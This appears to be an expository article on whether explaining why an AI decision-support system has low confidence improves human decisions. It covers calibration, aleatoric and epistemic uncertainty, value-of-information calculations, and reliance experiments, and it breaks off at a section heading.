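# Explaining uncertainty in AI recommendations: does stating the reason for low confidence improve human decisions?

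## What counts as a reason for uncertainty?

Decision-support systems give people predictions or recommendations but leave the decision to them. Doctors use them to estimate the risk of a disease, and others use them to price houses or sort loan applications. Every such system is wrong some of the time, so designers often attach a confidence score to its output. A more ambitious design also states why confidence is low, for instance because nobody entered a laboratory result. A colleague who is unsure usually explains why, and the explanation often settles what to do next. Experiments can test whether the same information from a machine leads people to better decisions, but the results are hard to interpret without some agreement on what a reason is and what "better" means.

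Take a patient whose record goes into a system that estimates the chance of a particular disease. The system returns 30%. It normally uses the result of a blood test, and this patient's record contains no such result. A designer could put any of these messages on the clinician's screen:

- "Chance of disease: 30%."
- "Chance of disease: 30%. Age and family history raise the estimate; normal blood pressure lowers it."
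- "Chance of disease: 30%. This estimate is uncertain because the blood test result is missing."

The message about age and blood pressure explains why the system predicted 30% rather than 10% or 60%. Most work on explainable AI aims at messages of this kind. The message about the blood test explains why the clinician should be cautious about relying on the 30%. It is an example of a stated reason, which is the explanation a system gives the user for its low confidence. A clinician could know exactly how much the patient's age contributed to the prediction and still not know that a test is missing.

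A stated reason can also be wrong. Suppose the record lacks a cholesterol value too, but the estimate would hardly change whatever that value was. A message that gives the missing cholesterol value as the reason for low confidence would be right that the value is missing but wrong about why the system is uncertain. A faithful reason names what actually lowered the system's confidence. Stating a reason can also create false assurance if the clinician trusts the 30% estimate more because the message sounds candid, even though the estimate is no more reliable than before.

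### Confidence and calibration

A confidence score is the probability a system assigns to its own output being correct. The patient's 30% is a probability of disease, so if the system had to give a yes-or-no answer, it would answer "no disease" with a confidence score of 70%.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy, and it can be checked by counting outcomes. Suppose a system gives each of 40 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and so predicts "no disease" with 70% confidence. If 12 of them have the disease, the prediction was right for 28 of the 40, or 70%, and the system is calibrated at that level. If 20 of them have it, the prediction was right for only 50%, so the system was overconfident.

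Calibration is measured across a group, so it can hide large differences between patients. Suppose all 40 patients lacked the blood test and the hospital later ran it. Ten test positive, and 9 of them have the disease. Thirty test negative, and 3 of them have it. The total is still 12 out of 40, so the original 30% was perfectly calibrated, but once the results are in, each patient's risk is either 90% or 10%. Now suppose 40 other patients have complete records, 12 of them also fall ill, and no available test could identify those 12 in advance. The same 30% is calibrated for both groups, though any clinician would want to handle them differently.

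Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case, which she cannot learn from the test's average reliability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) similarly criticizes methods that recalibrate a system after training. These methods are meant to close the gap between predicted and true probabilities, but the decision maker still cannot estimate how large that gap may be in a given case.

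### The main kinds of reason

The missing blood test is one reason among several that a system might have for low confidence. The table keeps to the same patient.

| Kind of reason | What it looks like for the patient | What could reduce the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Missing input | The record has no blood test result | Running the test, or finding the result |
| Noisy input | The result is there, but the measurement has a wide margin of error | Repeating the measurement |
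| Unfamiliar case | The patient is 19, and nearly all the training records come from people over 50 | More training records from young patients |
| Outcomes that vary by nature | Among patients with identical records, some fall ill and some do not | Nothing, as long as the system uses the same inputs |
| Conflicting evidence | The blood test points towards the disease and a scan points away from it | A further, independent finding |

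These kinds of reason overlap more than they appear to in a table. The conflict between blood test and scan may come from noise in one of them. The combination of results may also have been rare in the training records, which would make the patient unfamiliar to the system as well. Picking one label for such a case is a judgement, and different systems could reasonably pick different labels.

The table omits one source of error because a system can rarely detect it, and so can rarely give it as a reason for low confidence. Every learning method assumes some family of possible relations between inputs and outcomes, and the true relation may lie outside that family. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call this model uncertainty and consider it very difficult to capture, let alone quantify. In practice, developers mostly assume that their chosen family is adequate.

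### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually divide these causes into two types. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in outcomes among cases that look identical in the data the system uses. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the system's limited knowledge, for example when it was trained on too few similar cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give 50% in both cases, but they could resolve their uncertainty about the word, unlike the coin flip, by looking it up.

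Under this scheme, uncertainty about the unfamiliar 19-year-old is epistemic, while uncertainty from noise and natural variation is aleatoric. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) includes in the aleatoric category measurement error, randomness in physical quantities, and the possibility that the inputs are not enough to explain the outcome.

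A single probability cannot separate chance from ignorance. Someone who knows that a coin is fair predicts heads with probability one half, and so does someone who knows nothing about the coin and considers every possible bias equally likely, because the biases average out. To detect ignorance, engineers compare the outputs of a set of models. They train the same network several times from different random starts, or run one network repeatedly while switching off a random part of it each time. The models should agree where the training data settle the answer, but their outputs vary where the data leave it open, because each model fills the gap differently.

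The standard way to turn that scatter into a number uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. For a set of models one calculates two quantities. Total entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Average entropy is what comes out if one takes each model's entropy separately and then averages. The difference between them measures how far the models disagree:

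total entropy = average entropy + disagreement

Developers read average entropy as the aleatoric part and disagreement as the epistemic part. Two pairs of models show how it works.

| Outputs of the two models | Averaged prediction | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

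A user who sees only the averaged prediction gets 50% from both pairs. They can't tell that both models in one pair predict about 50%, while the models in the other predict opposite outcomes with fairly high confidence.

For quantities such as prices, variance plays the same role as entropy. In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) trained a network on American house prices and ran it 25 times per house with random neurons switched off. As one would hope, the epistemic part was usually larger for rare combinations, such as small houses in rich areas and large houses in poor ones, while the aleatoric part was spread more evenly.

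But the decomposition has known faults that matter when turning it into a message for users. If a very large set of models gives outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the usual mathematical representation of complete ignorance, total entropy is again 1 bit and average entropy is 0.72 bits, so disagreement is only 0.28 bits. Disagreement is nearly twice as high for the two confident models with outputs of 0.9 and 0.1. Wimmer and colleagues consider this a defect, since a measure of ignorance ought to reach its maximum when ignorance is complete. They also point out that the aleatoric figure comes from the same imperfect models, so it is distorted by whatever they have failed to learn. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, add that disagreement stays low when the models give vague but different answers. With outputs of 0.6 and 0.4, it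 is about 0.03 bits, although the two models would recommend opposite decisions. Researchers have proposed replacements, including measures that compare the models pair by pair, but Gillis and Trappenberg do not claim that any one of them performs best in practice.

### Where missing input belongs

For the patient without a blood test, suppose the developers have trained five models on thousands of patients who also lacked the test. About 30% of such patients have the disease, and all five models output 0.3. Total entropy and average entropy are both 0.88 bits, so disagreement is zero. The decomposition therefore classifies the uncertainty as entirely aleatoric, which many authors gloss as "irreducible". But a blood test would bring the patient's risk to either 90% or 10%, and the entropy in both cases is 0.47 bits, so the test would remove almost half of the supposedly irreducible uncertainty.

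Researchers disagree on whether uncertainty from unmeasured factors is aleatoric or epistemic. Holstein and colleagues call it aleatoric for a fixed set of variables, because more examples of the same kind will not reduce it, though they note that adding a relevant variable might. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating sets of models, also calls it aleatoric and treats measuring extra features as a reformulation of the problem. *CURE-AI* (2026), a conceptual framework for clinical systems by Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha, instead classes missing patient data as epistemic because a clinician can obtain them, and reserves "aleatoric" for biological variability. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a review of motion prediction for self-driving cars, also classes factors that the input features fail to capture, such as road conditions and weather,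 as epistemic.

Part of this disagreement arises because the researchers are describing different situations. Holstein and colleagues mean factors that no record in the data set contains, like the unusual features of one particular house. Zikos and colleagues mean a value that the system normally uses but lacks for one patient, which is what "missing input" means here. This distinction does not settle the dispute, because *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) deals with the second situation, in a system that can request further values one at a time, and still treats the doubt that remains before the next request as aleatoric.

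Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain the continuing disagreement by pointing out that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" depend on the setting, meaning the inputs, the possible outcomes and the family of models under consideration. Adding a feature can separate two groups that overlapped, which lowers aleatoric uncertainty. But the model then has more to learn from the same number of examples, so epistemic uncertainty rises. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split "a modeling convention rather than a property intrinsic to the data". Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, find that the two types are also hard to separate when outcomes are yes-or-no, because a single probability determines both the prediction and its apparent randomness. Leaving out a variable therefore distorts both or neither.

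*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not aleatoric and cannot be reduced by more training data, yet can be removed by a single measurement. In its construction, one hidden yes-or-no fact fixes the outcome, so the uncertainty is one bit and none of it is random. No amount of the kind of data the system meets in use bears on that fact, but one observation of a different kind reveals it. Whether uncertainty is "reducible" therefore depends on what data one is allowed to collect. This seems the right way to think about the blood test. The clinician can order it today, while the engineer could add a million records that lack the test without reducing the uncertainty.

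The choice of label can affect what a system does. Under one of the rules that Zikos and colleagues propose, a system asks for missing data only if its epistemic uncertainty exceeds a threshold. If a developer measured epistemic uncertainty by disagreement, the result for the patient above would be zero, and the system would never request the blood test. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that these two terms can't cover all the quantities researchers want to express, and this seems to be an example. Whichever label is correct, a clinician can use a message that names the missing test.

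How the system handles a missing test result also affects the probability it reports. The correct prediction averages over the results the test might have had. A quarter of such patients would test positive and three quarters negative, so the average chance of disease is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. Many systems instead use imputation, which fills in the missing value with an estimate. *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification* shows that filling in the mean biases the prediction because it treats a guess as an observation. If the system in the example filled in "negative", the more likely result, it would report a 10% chance of disease. Its confidence in "no disease" would be 90% instead of 70%, even though nobody ran the test.

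### How researchers measure the effect on decisions

To find out whether stating a faithful reason for uncertainty helps, most experimenters borrow a design from research on human advisers. The participant makes an estimate alone, sees the advice, and then can revise the estimate. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how well people distinguish good AI advice from bad, and 20 of them used a sequence of this type. Twenty of the 22 also recruited novices, so there is little evidence about professionals.

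Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the system's advice, whatever the person says about trust. When the decision is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves after seeing it:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone guesses that a house is worth $200,000. The system advises $300,000, and the person settles on $275,000. The person moved $75,000 of the $100,000 toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means the person adopted it outright.

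That formula does not include the true price, so the weight of advice is 0.75 whether the person's estimate improved or got worse. If the house is worth $290,000, the person's error has fallen from $90,000 to $15,000. If it is worth $210,000, the error has grown from $10,000 to $65,000. Holstein and colleagues used this measure to test whether the type of uncertainty changes reliance. They gave their first group of participants a price range for each house and deliberately set its midpoint away from the true price by three quarters of the stated margin. A participant who moved all the way to the midpoint would have scored a perfect 1 with an estimate that was off by that amount.

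For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can count mistakes directly. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct. For example, three people might respond differently to a system whose advice is right in eight of ten decisions.

| How the person treats the advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Correct decisions |
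|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all ten | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Follows five, picked without regard to quality | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Follows seven, all of them right | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Decisions improve when people rely on the system selectively. The person who follows every recommendation relies on it most but does not make the best decisions. A general drop in reliance is not necessarily an improvement either. The person in the middle row halved over-reliance, but accuracy fell from eight to five, and a study that reported only over-reliance could present this as a success. Raees and Papangelis reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They observe that simply agreeing with a highly accurate system can look like good judgement when it is only compliance.

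Trust is an attitude, distinct from behaviour, and experimenters mostly measure it by asking people. A person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or trust it because it tends to confirm what they already thought. Stating the reason for low confidence could therefore raise trust without changing behaviour, or change behaviour without making decisions more accurate, so a finding about one of these outcomes is weak evidence about the others.

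Even accuracy can be an inadequate measure in the case of the patient with the missing blood test. The sensible response to that message may be to order the test rather than accept or reject the 30%. An experiment that only lets participants keep or revise an answer cannot record that response, although it is the one a stated reason is best suited to prompt.

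## When can knowing the reason lead to a better decision?

Ordering a missing test takes time and money, so it is not always the right response to a message saying that the test is missing. The standard approach in decision theory is to value information by how much it lowers the expected loss of the best available action. Information is therefore worth nothing if the best action is the same with or without it. A stated reason for low confidence can be valued the same way, so a clinician who would have done the same thing without it gains nothing from it, even if she likes having it.

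Knowing the reason for low confidence can change which action is best in three ways. The person may learn that information is missing and get it. She may learn that the system did not use a particular fact she already knows. Or she may learn that the confidence score does not apply to the case in front of her.

### Getting the missing information

Suppose the system estimates a patient's chance of disease at 30% and the clinician must decide whether to treat. Leaving a sick patient untreated carries a loss of 2, treating a healthy one carries a loss of 1, and correct decisions carry no loss. The expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 if she treats and 0.3 × 2 = 0.60 if she doesn't, so she should not treat. Treatment becomes the better choice only when the probability of disease exceeds one third.

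The record lacks the result of a test, and running the test adds 0.1 to the loss. The test is 90% sensitive (it comes back positive for 90% of patients who have the disease) and 90% specific (it comes back negative for 90% of those who don't), so the probabilities differ from those for the blood test in the previous section. Of 1,000 such patients, 300 are ill, and the test detects 270 of them and misses 30. Of the 700 who are healthy, 70 test positive. The clinician treats everyone with a positive result, 79% of whom are ill, and no one with a negative result, 4.5% of whom are ill. With a loss of 1 for each of the 70 needless treatments and 2 for each of the 30 missed cases, the total loss is 70 + 60 = 130, or 0.13 per patient. The test therefore reduces the expected loss from 0.60 to 0.13, or to 0.23 when the loss from running the test is included.

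Another patient's record does contain the result, and the system's 30% already reflects it. Repeating the test adds no information if it would give the same result, as it would if something in the patient's blood caused the error. In that case, ordering the repeat adds 0.1 to the original 0.60. If the lab had mishandled the sample instead, a repeat could be useful and the calculation would change.

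On a screen that shows only "30%", the two patients look identical. If they are equally common, the average losses are as follows.

| What the clinician does | Result missing | Result already used | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tests | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Always tests | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.465 |
| Tests only when a message names the missing result | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.415 |

Knowing the reason is worth 0.465 − 0.415 = 0.05, or half the price of a test, because it saves one pointless test for every two patients. How much it helps depends on what the clinician would have done without it. The 0.05 applies to a clinician who knows that half of these estimates lack the test result and sensibly tests everybody. For a clinician who takes every 30% estimate at face value and never tests, the same message is worth 0.185.

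The value of knowing the reason also depends on how often the result is missing. If 90% of records lack it, testing everybody is nearly right, and the reason is worth only 0.01. If 10% lack it, the best blanket policy is to test nobody, and the reason is worth 0.037. The value peaks at just under 0.08 when about 21% of records lack the result, because the two blanket policies then do equally well.

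Whether the test is worth doing also depends on the patient's estimated risk. If the estimate were 3% instead of 30%, a positive result would raise it only to about 22%. The clinician still wouldn't treat, so the test would be a waste. With these costs, the test is worth doing only for patients whose estimated risk is between about 11% and 73%. A system that reported every missing value would therefore produce many accurate messages that don't help the clinician decide.

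The calculation implicitly assumes that a clinician who sees no message will infer that the system already has the patient's test result. Without that inference, she can't safely skip the test. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), a theoretical paper on algorithms that choose which facts to show people, examines this kind of inference. It finds that when people also interpret why the algorithm revealed something, the best algorithms become more complex and may confuse naive users. A designer could avoid some of these problems by always displaying whether the system used the result.

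### Using what the system lacks

Sometimes the clinician already has the missing result. For example, the patient may have brought a letter from another hospital reporting a positive test, while the screen shows 30%.

If the system never received the result, she should combine it with the system's estimate of 0.30. A positive result is nine times as likely in an ill patient as in a healthy one (90% against 10%), so odds of 3 to 7 become 27 to 7, a probability of 0.79, and she should treat. If the system did have the result, she should stay at 0.30 and not treat. The patient's other findings alone would have put the risk below 5%, and the positive test raised it to 30%. Both calculations assume that the test's errors are independent of the other findings.

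Stating the reason prevents two mistakes by showing her whether the system used the test result. If she stays at 0.30 when the system lacked the result, she ignores the test and leaves the patient untreated at an expected loss of 1.59, when treating would have an expected loss of 0.21. If she moves to 0.79 when the system had the result, she counts the test twice and treats at an expected loss of 0.70 instead of 0.60. Ignoring the test is much worse here, but counting it twice would be worse if the loss from a needless treatment were 4 instead of 1.

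Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, give this problem a general form. For squared error and some related measures of loss, they prove that

gain from AI advice = value of the new information − penalty for misusing it

The advice makes decisions worse when the penalty exceeds the value. They study a person who treats the AI's output as independent evidence even though it rests partly on facts she already has. The effect depends on the overlap, which is the share of the AI's evidence that she already knew. With little overlap, the advice still helps her. With moderate overlap, a weak AI harms her decisions and only a strong one helps. With high overlap, it is never best to give her the AI's advice.

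One of their examples shows how large the error can get. A disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a clinician and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the AI had merely repeated the clinician's reading of the same X-ray, its flag would add nothing and the probability would still be 6.5%. The clinician cannot tell from the two flags alone whether the AI's flag is independent or a repeat of her own.

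A missing input changes the overlap from one patient to the next, so a clinician can't rely on experience alone to learn it, even if overlap stays roughly constant within a field as AI improves, as Amin and colleagues argue. If she knows that the system usually has a test result, she would be misled when the result is missing and she isn't told.

### When the score does not apply to the case

For an unfamiliar patient, such as the 19-year-old in the previous section, a score that is calibrated overall can still be far off. Suppose the system gives 1,000 patients a score of 30%, and 300 of them are ill. If 100 of the 1,000 are young and 48 of those 100 are ill, the clinician should treat the young patients.

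A message that the system has data on few patients of this age would give her a reason not to rely on the 30%. Unlike a message about a missing test, though, it gives her nothing to use instead, since nobody has counted the 48. To make a better decision, she needs some other basis for it, such as her own experience with young patients or a specialist to whom she can refer them.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove a related result about calibration, with groups defined by the person's own confidence instead of by age. They assume that a rational clinician becomes more inclined to treat, never less, as either her own or the system's confidence that the patient is ill rises. They show that in infinitely many situations, no decision rule that meets their assumption gives the best decisions, even though the system's score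 is perfectly calibrated and her own confidence is a sound guide. A score that is right on average across all her levels of confidence can still be wrong at any particular level.

In the hospital letter example, suppose the clinician has positive results for two patients. The screen shows 20% for the first, whose result the system lacked, and 30% for the second, whose result it used. The correct probabilities are 69% for the first and 30% for the second. She should therefore treat only the first patient, who has the lower score, but she could not work that out from the scores alone.

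They propose changing the score. They call a score human-aligned if the actual chance of disease never falls as the score or the person's own confidence rises. They prove that some sensible rule gives the best decisions if this condition holds, and comes close if it holds approximately. Developers can achieve alignment by calibrating the score separately at each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the clinician would enter that she was fairly sure both patients were ill. Given enough past cases, the system would learn to report about 69% for the first patient and still report 30% for the second. She would then make the right treatment decisions without being told that a test was missing. Recalibration is therefore an alternative to giving reasons, at least where the person can state her own confidence before she sees the system's.

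### When a reason is worth nothing

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, provide a general way to measure what a piece of information could add to decisions that people already make:

value = best payoff from the decisions plus the information − best payoff from the decisions alone

"Best" here means the payoff of an ideal user who knows all the relevant probabilities. The value is near zero if the information is unrelated to the outcome, or if people's decisions already reflect it. Guo and colleagues apply the measure to AI predictions and to individual facts about a case, but it works equally well for a stated reason.

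Knowing the reason for low confidence doesn't improve a decision if it wouldn't change which available action is best. In an emergency, the clinician may have to decide before a laboratory could return a test result. If she also knows nothing beyond what is in the record, and 30% is the right average for patients without the test, she should act on 30% whether or not she knows why it is uncertain.

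Two other conditions each rule out only one of the ways the reason can help. If the person knows nothing that the system lacks, she has no knowledge to neglect or count twice, though she might still order the test. If the score already accounts for everything that matters, for instance because the developers checked its calibration among young patients and corrected it, a warning about the patient's age shouldn't change her decision, though ordering a test could still be worthwhile.

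A message can have value even when it describes something that can't be fixed. Telling a clinician that outcomes vary among patients like this one, and that no further test would help, can stop her from ordering one anyway. The whole 0.05 in the table came from tests that she did not order.

### Do people update as the theory assumes?

All of these values are upper limits. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an earlier account of Guo and colleagues' approach, acknowledges that the approach measures what an ideal decision maker could gain. Real people might fail to shift from 30% to 79%, or to stay at 30%, when they should.

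In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists. The experiment, first circulated in 2023, used a chest X-ray classifier from 2019. The radiologists read X-rays with or without the AI's predicted probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. The researchers scored them by agreement with a panel of five experienced specialists. Clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

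The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, but two errors best explained the results. They gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its output as independent of what they had seen in the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues show that AI advice would still help if radiologists made only the first error, but the second can make it harmful. A message about what information the system used might correct that second error. Diagnoses got better when the AI was highly confident and worse when it was uncertain, which is when a system would have a reason for low confidence to state.

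*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people underweight AI advice. It used verbal recommendations instead of precise probabilities, and participants relied on their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, published in *Management Science*, offers the most encouraging evidence that people can do better when told what the system knows. Participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help, and sometimes had useful information that it lacked. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using about the same weights whether or not they knew something extra. This raised their errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing people which inputs the algorithm used cut prediction error by 25%. In a third, teaching people to depart from the algorithm only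 based on their private information cut it by 34%.

This situation resembles that of the clinician with the letter, and the gains are large. But the participants received a description of the algorithm's inputs, not a reason for low confidence in one prediction. The benefit was less clear in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, where Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) prompted people online to think about relevant factors that were not available to a model. The prompts changed how people combined those factors with the model's output but did not necessarily improve their predictions. Perhaps people also need to know how much a missing factor matters. The clinician could get to 79% only because she knew how accurate the test was.

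The house-price experiment by Guo and colleagues compared how much information could help people in theory with how much it did help them. The researchers had 421 Americans estimate prices from six facts about each house, two of which were labeled "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people could make little sense of them. Participants then revised their estimates with help from one of two AI models. One model used all six facts, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers made the two models about equally accurate. For an ideal user, the six-fact model would have reduced error by 4.61 percentage points and the four-fact model by 2.00. Real participants reduced their errors by 6.24 points with the six-fact model and 5.96 with the four-fact model, so the six-fact model's advantage was about 0.3 points instead of the expected 2.6.

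Some participants also saw highlights on the facts that gave the model information people tended to lack. With the six-fact model, adding highlights to an ordinary explanation cut errors by 6.94 points, compared with 5.88 for the ordinary explanation alone and 5.96 for no explanation. With the four-fact model, which had less new information to offer, people who saw highlights improved by only 5.31 points, below the average for that model. Pointing people towards new information seems to help when there is enough of it. But the researchers built the difference between the models into the task, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

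Matching the score to human confidence has had a smaller effect so far. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), 703 people played a card game. They saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, and could revise the guess after seeing a perfectly calibrated AI's confidence. The researchers varied how well the AI's confidence aligned with the players' own by choosing which cards the players saw. Players whose first guess was not the best one were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess in the well-aligned groups than in the badly aligned one.

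That comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit, because a hospital can't choose what its clinicians notice. The more practical test kept the badly aligned cards and recalibrated the AI's confidence to the players' own. The chance of ending on the best guess rose by about 2 percentage points, but the evidence for a gain was weak among players who started with the wrong guess. The researchers expect a larger gain from finer calibration or more data.

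## What does a confidence score achieve without a reason?

A stated reason normally comes with a confidence score, so the fair test of a reason compares decisions made with both to decisions made with the score alone. Experiments since 2020 show that people usually rely more on advice when it comes with high confidence, and less when it comes with low confidence or a phrase expressing doubt. The effect on the accuracy of their decisions is much less consistent. Some experiments found no gain, others found a small one, and the largest gains came from scores that no real system could produce.

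### Trust can follow the score without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 online workers predict, with a model's help, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person from 1994 census data, such as age and occupation. They earned five cents for a correct prediction and lost two for a wrong one. The researchers first trained the workers to predict about as well on their own as the model did. Some workers also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

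Workers who saw this score trusted the model more when its confidence was high, even in a version of the task where they had to hand over a case to the model without seeing its prediction. But their final predictions were no more accurate. With only nine workers in each of eight versions of the task, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain, though there is also a good reason to expect none.

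A low confidence score can show people when to fall back on their own judgement, but this helps only if their judgement is better than the system's in those cases. Suppose a system handles 100 cases. It reports high confidence in 60 and gets 54 of them right. It reports low confidence in the other 40 and gets 24 right, for a total of 78. A person who follows the system only when its confidence is high gets the same 54, plus however many of the other 40 she can get right herself. If she gets 24 of those right, the total is still 78, even though she relied on the system exactly when its confidence was high. If she gets 32 right, the total rises to 86.

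Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers such an advantage. They trained a second model without marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and told the workers that they had information the model lacked. The second model was right 83% of the time, against 84% for the full model, so knowing marital status probably gave people little to add.

A skin cancer experiment shows how badly a score can match people's strengths. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 lay people to judge whether 15 images of skin lesions showed cancer, first alone and then with a model's advice. The participants were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with the model, which was right 80% of the time by itself. The model made three mistakes:

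| Model's confidence in its wrong answer | Participants who were right before seeing it |
|---|---|
| 94% | 86% |
| 82% | 74% |
| 64% | 12% |

Most participants could have corrected the model on the two images where its confidence was high, whereas on the low-confidence image, most had already made the same mistake. Three images are too few to generalize from, but they show that a person and a system can have complementary strengths that the confidence score doesn't identify.

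### Where a score did improve decisions

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, did find that showing a model's uncertainty improved decisions. Their 445 participants predicted income, creditworthiness or students' grades without help, with a model's prediction, or with the prediction and a display of its uncertainty. The prediction produced most of the improvement. The display added a smaller gain that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

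The participants had no more information than the model, so extra knowledge does not explain why they benefited when the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study did not. A more likely explanation is that people who are worse than a model at a task lose accuracy when they overrule it without good cause, and a display of high confidence may stop them from doing so. Only 7 of the 148 participants who saw the display were more accurate than the model, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only the prediction.

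The uncertainty estimates were also better than one could expect from a deployed system. The researchers altered each case slightly 100 times, recorded how much the model's output varied, and checked the estimates against the true answers before showing them to anyone. They point out that this check would be impossible in real use, where the answers are unknown. The result is therefore closer to what a good score could achieve than to what an ordinary one does.

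Subramanian et al. (2023), in *Combining Uncertainty Information With AI Recommendations Supports Calibration With Domain Knowledge*, also found higher accuracy when people identified plants and animals in images. Their display gave a probability for each possible label rather than a single score, so someone who doubted the model's first choice could see how likely the alternatives were. Participants did not become more confident in their own answers as their accuracy rose, and those who knew more about the subject became appropriately less confident.

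### Putting doubt into words

Chatbots can express doubt in words instead of a number. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 Americans who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the internet, and most also saw answers adapted from those Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave in July 2023. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on four and wrong on four. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but". Others saw impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but".

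| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half with "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Half with "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person phrase lowered agreement and raised accuracy by about nine points, and both effects were statistically significant. People's stated willingness to use the system also fell, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, though their ratings of its trustworthiness hardly changed.

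This is odd because the researchers attached the phrase to right and wrong answers equally often, so nobody could use it to tell them apart. The phrase seems to have made people warier of the system in general. When the AI was wrong and its answer included no expression of doubt, participants in the first-person group were still right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people who never saw such an expression.

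General wariness helps when half of the advice is wrong and people can look things up. Participants used their own internet search for 34% of responses when the AI's answer began with "I'm not sure", compared with 23% for the other answers. If the advice had been right nine times out of ten and impossible to check, the same wariness could have made their decisions worse. Even in the study's more favourable conditions, the phrase only restored accuracy to roughly that of people who had no AI.

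The way confidence is expressed may matter, but the evidence is thin. The impersonal phrases had weaker effects that were not significant, but the difference in accuracy between the two wordings was not significant either. Cao and colleagues compared numerical formats. When participants saw frequencies, such as how many of 100 similar cases the model would get right, they became more likely to switch to the model's answer as its confidence rose. This did not happen with percentages, though with about a dozen people per format, the experiment could have missed an effect. Frequencies also did not reduce over-reliance. When the model was wrong and the participant had first disagreed with it, people switched to the wrong answer in 12 of 21 cases with frequencies and in 8 of 18 with no score. In a second experiment by Marusich and colleagues, 600 people saw uncertainty drawn in four ways, and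 the type of drawing made no difference to accuracy.

Telling people the system's overall accuracy could also make a confidence score less effective. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which confidence percentages had little effect on how much participants relied on the model when they also saw how accurate it had been on test data. They cite another in which people relied more on an AI when they were told its accuracy, even if the figure was 50% on a two-way choice, which is no better than guessing. Perhaps people form a general opinion of the system and then pay less attention to how its confidence varies from case to case.

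### What a miscalibrated score does to someone who believes it

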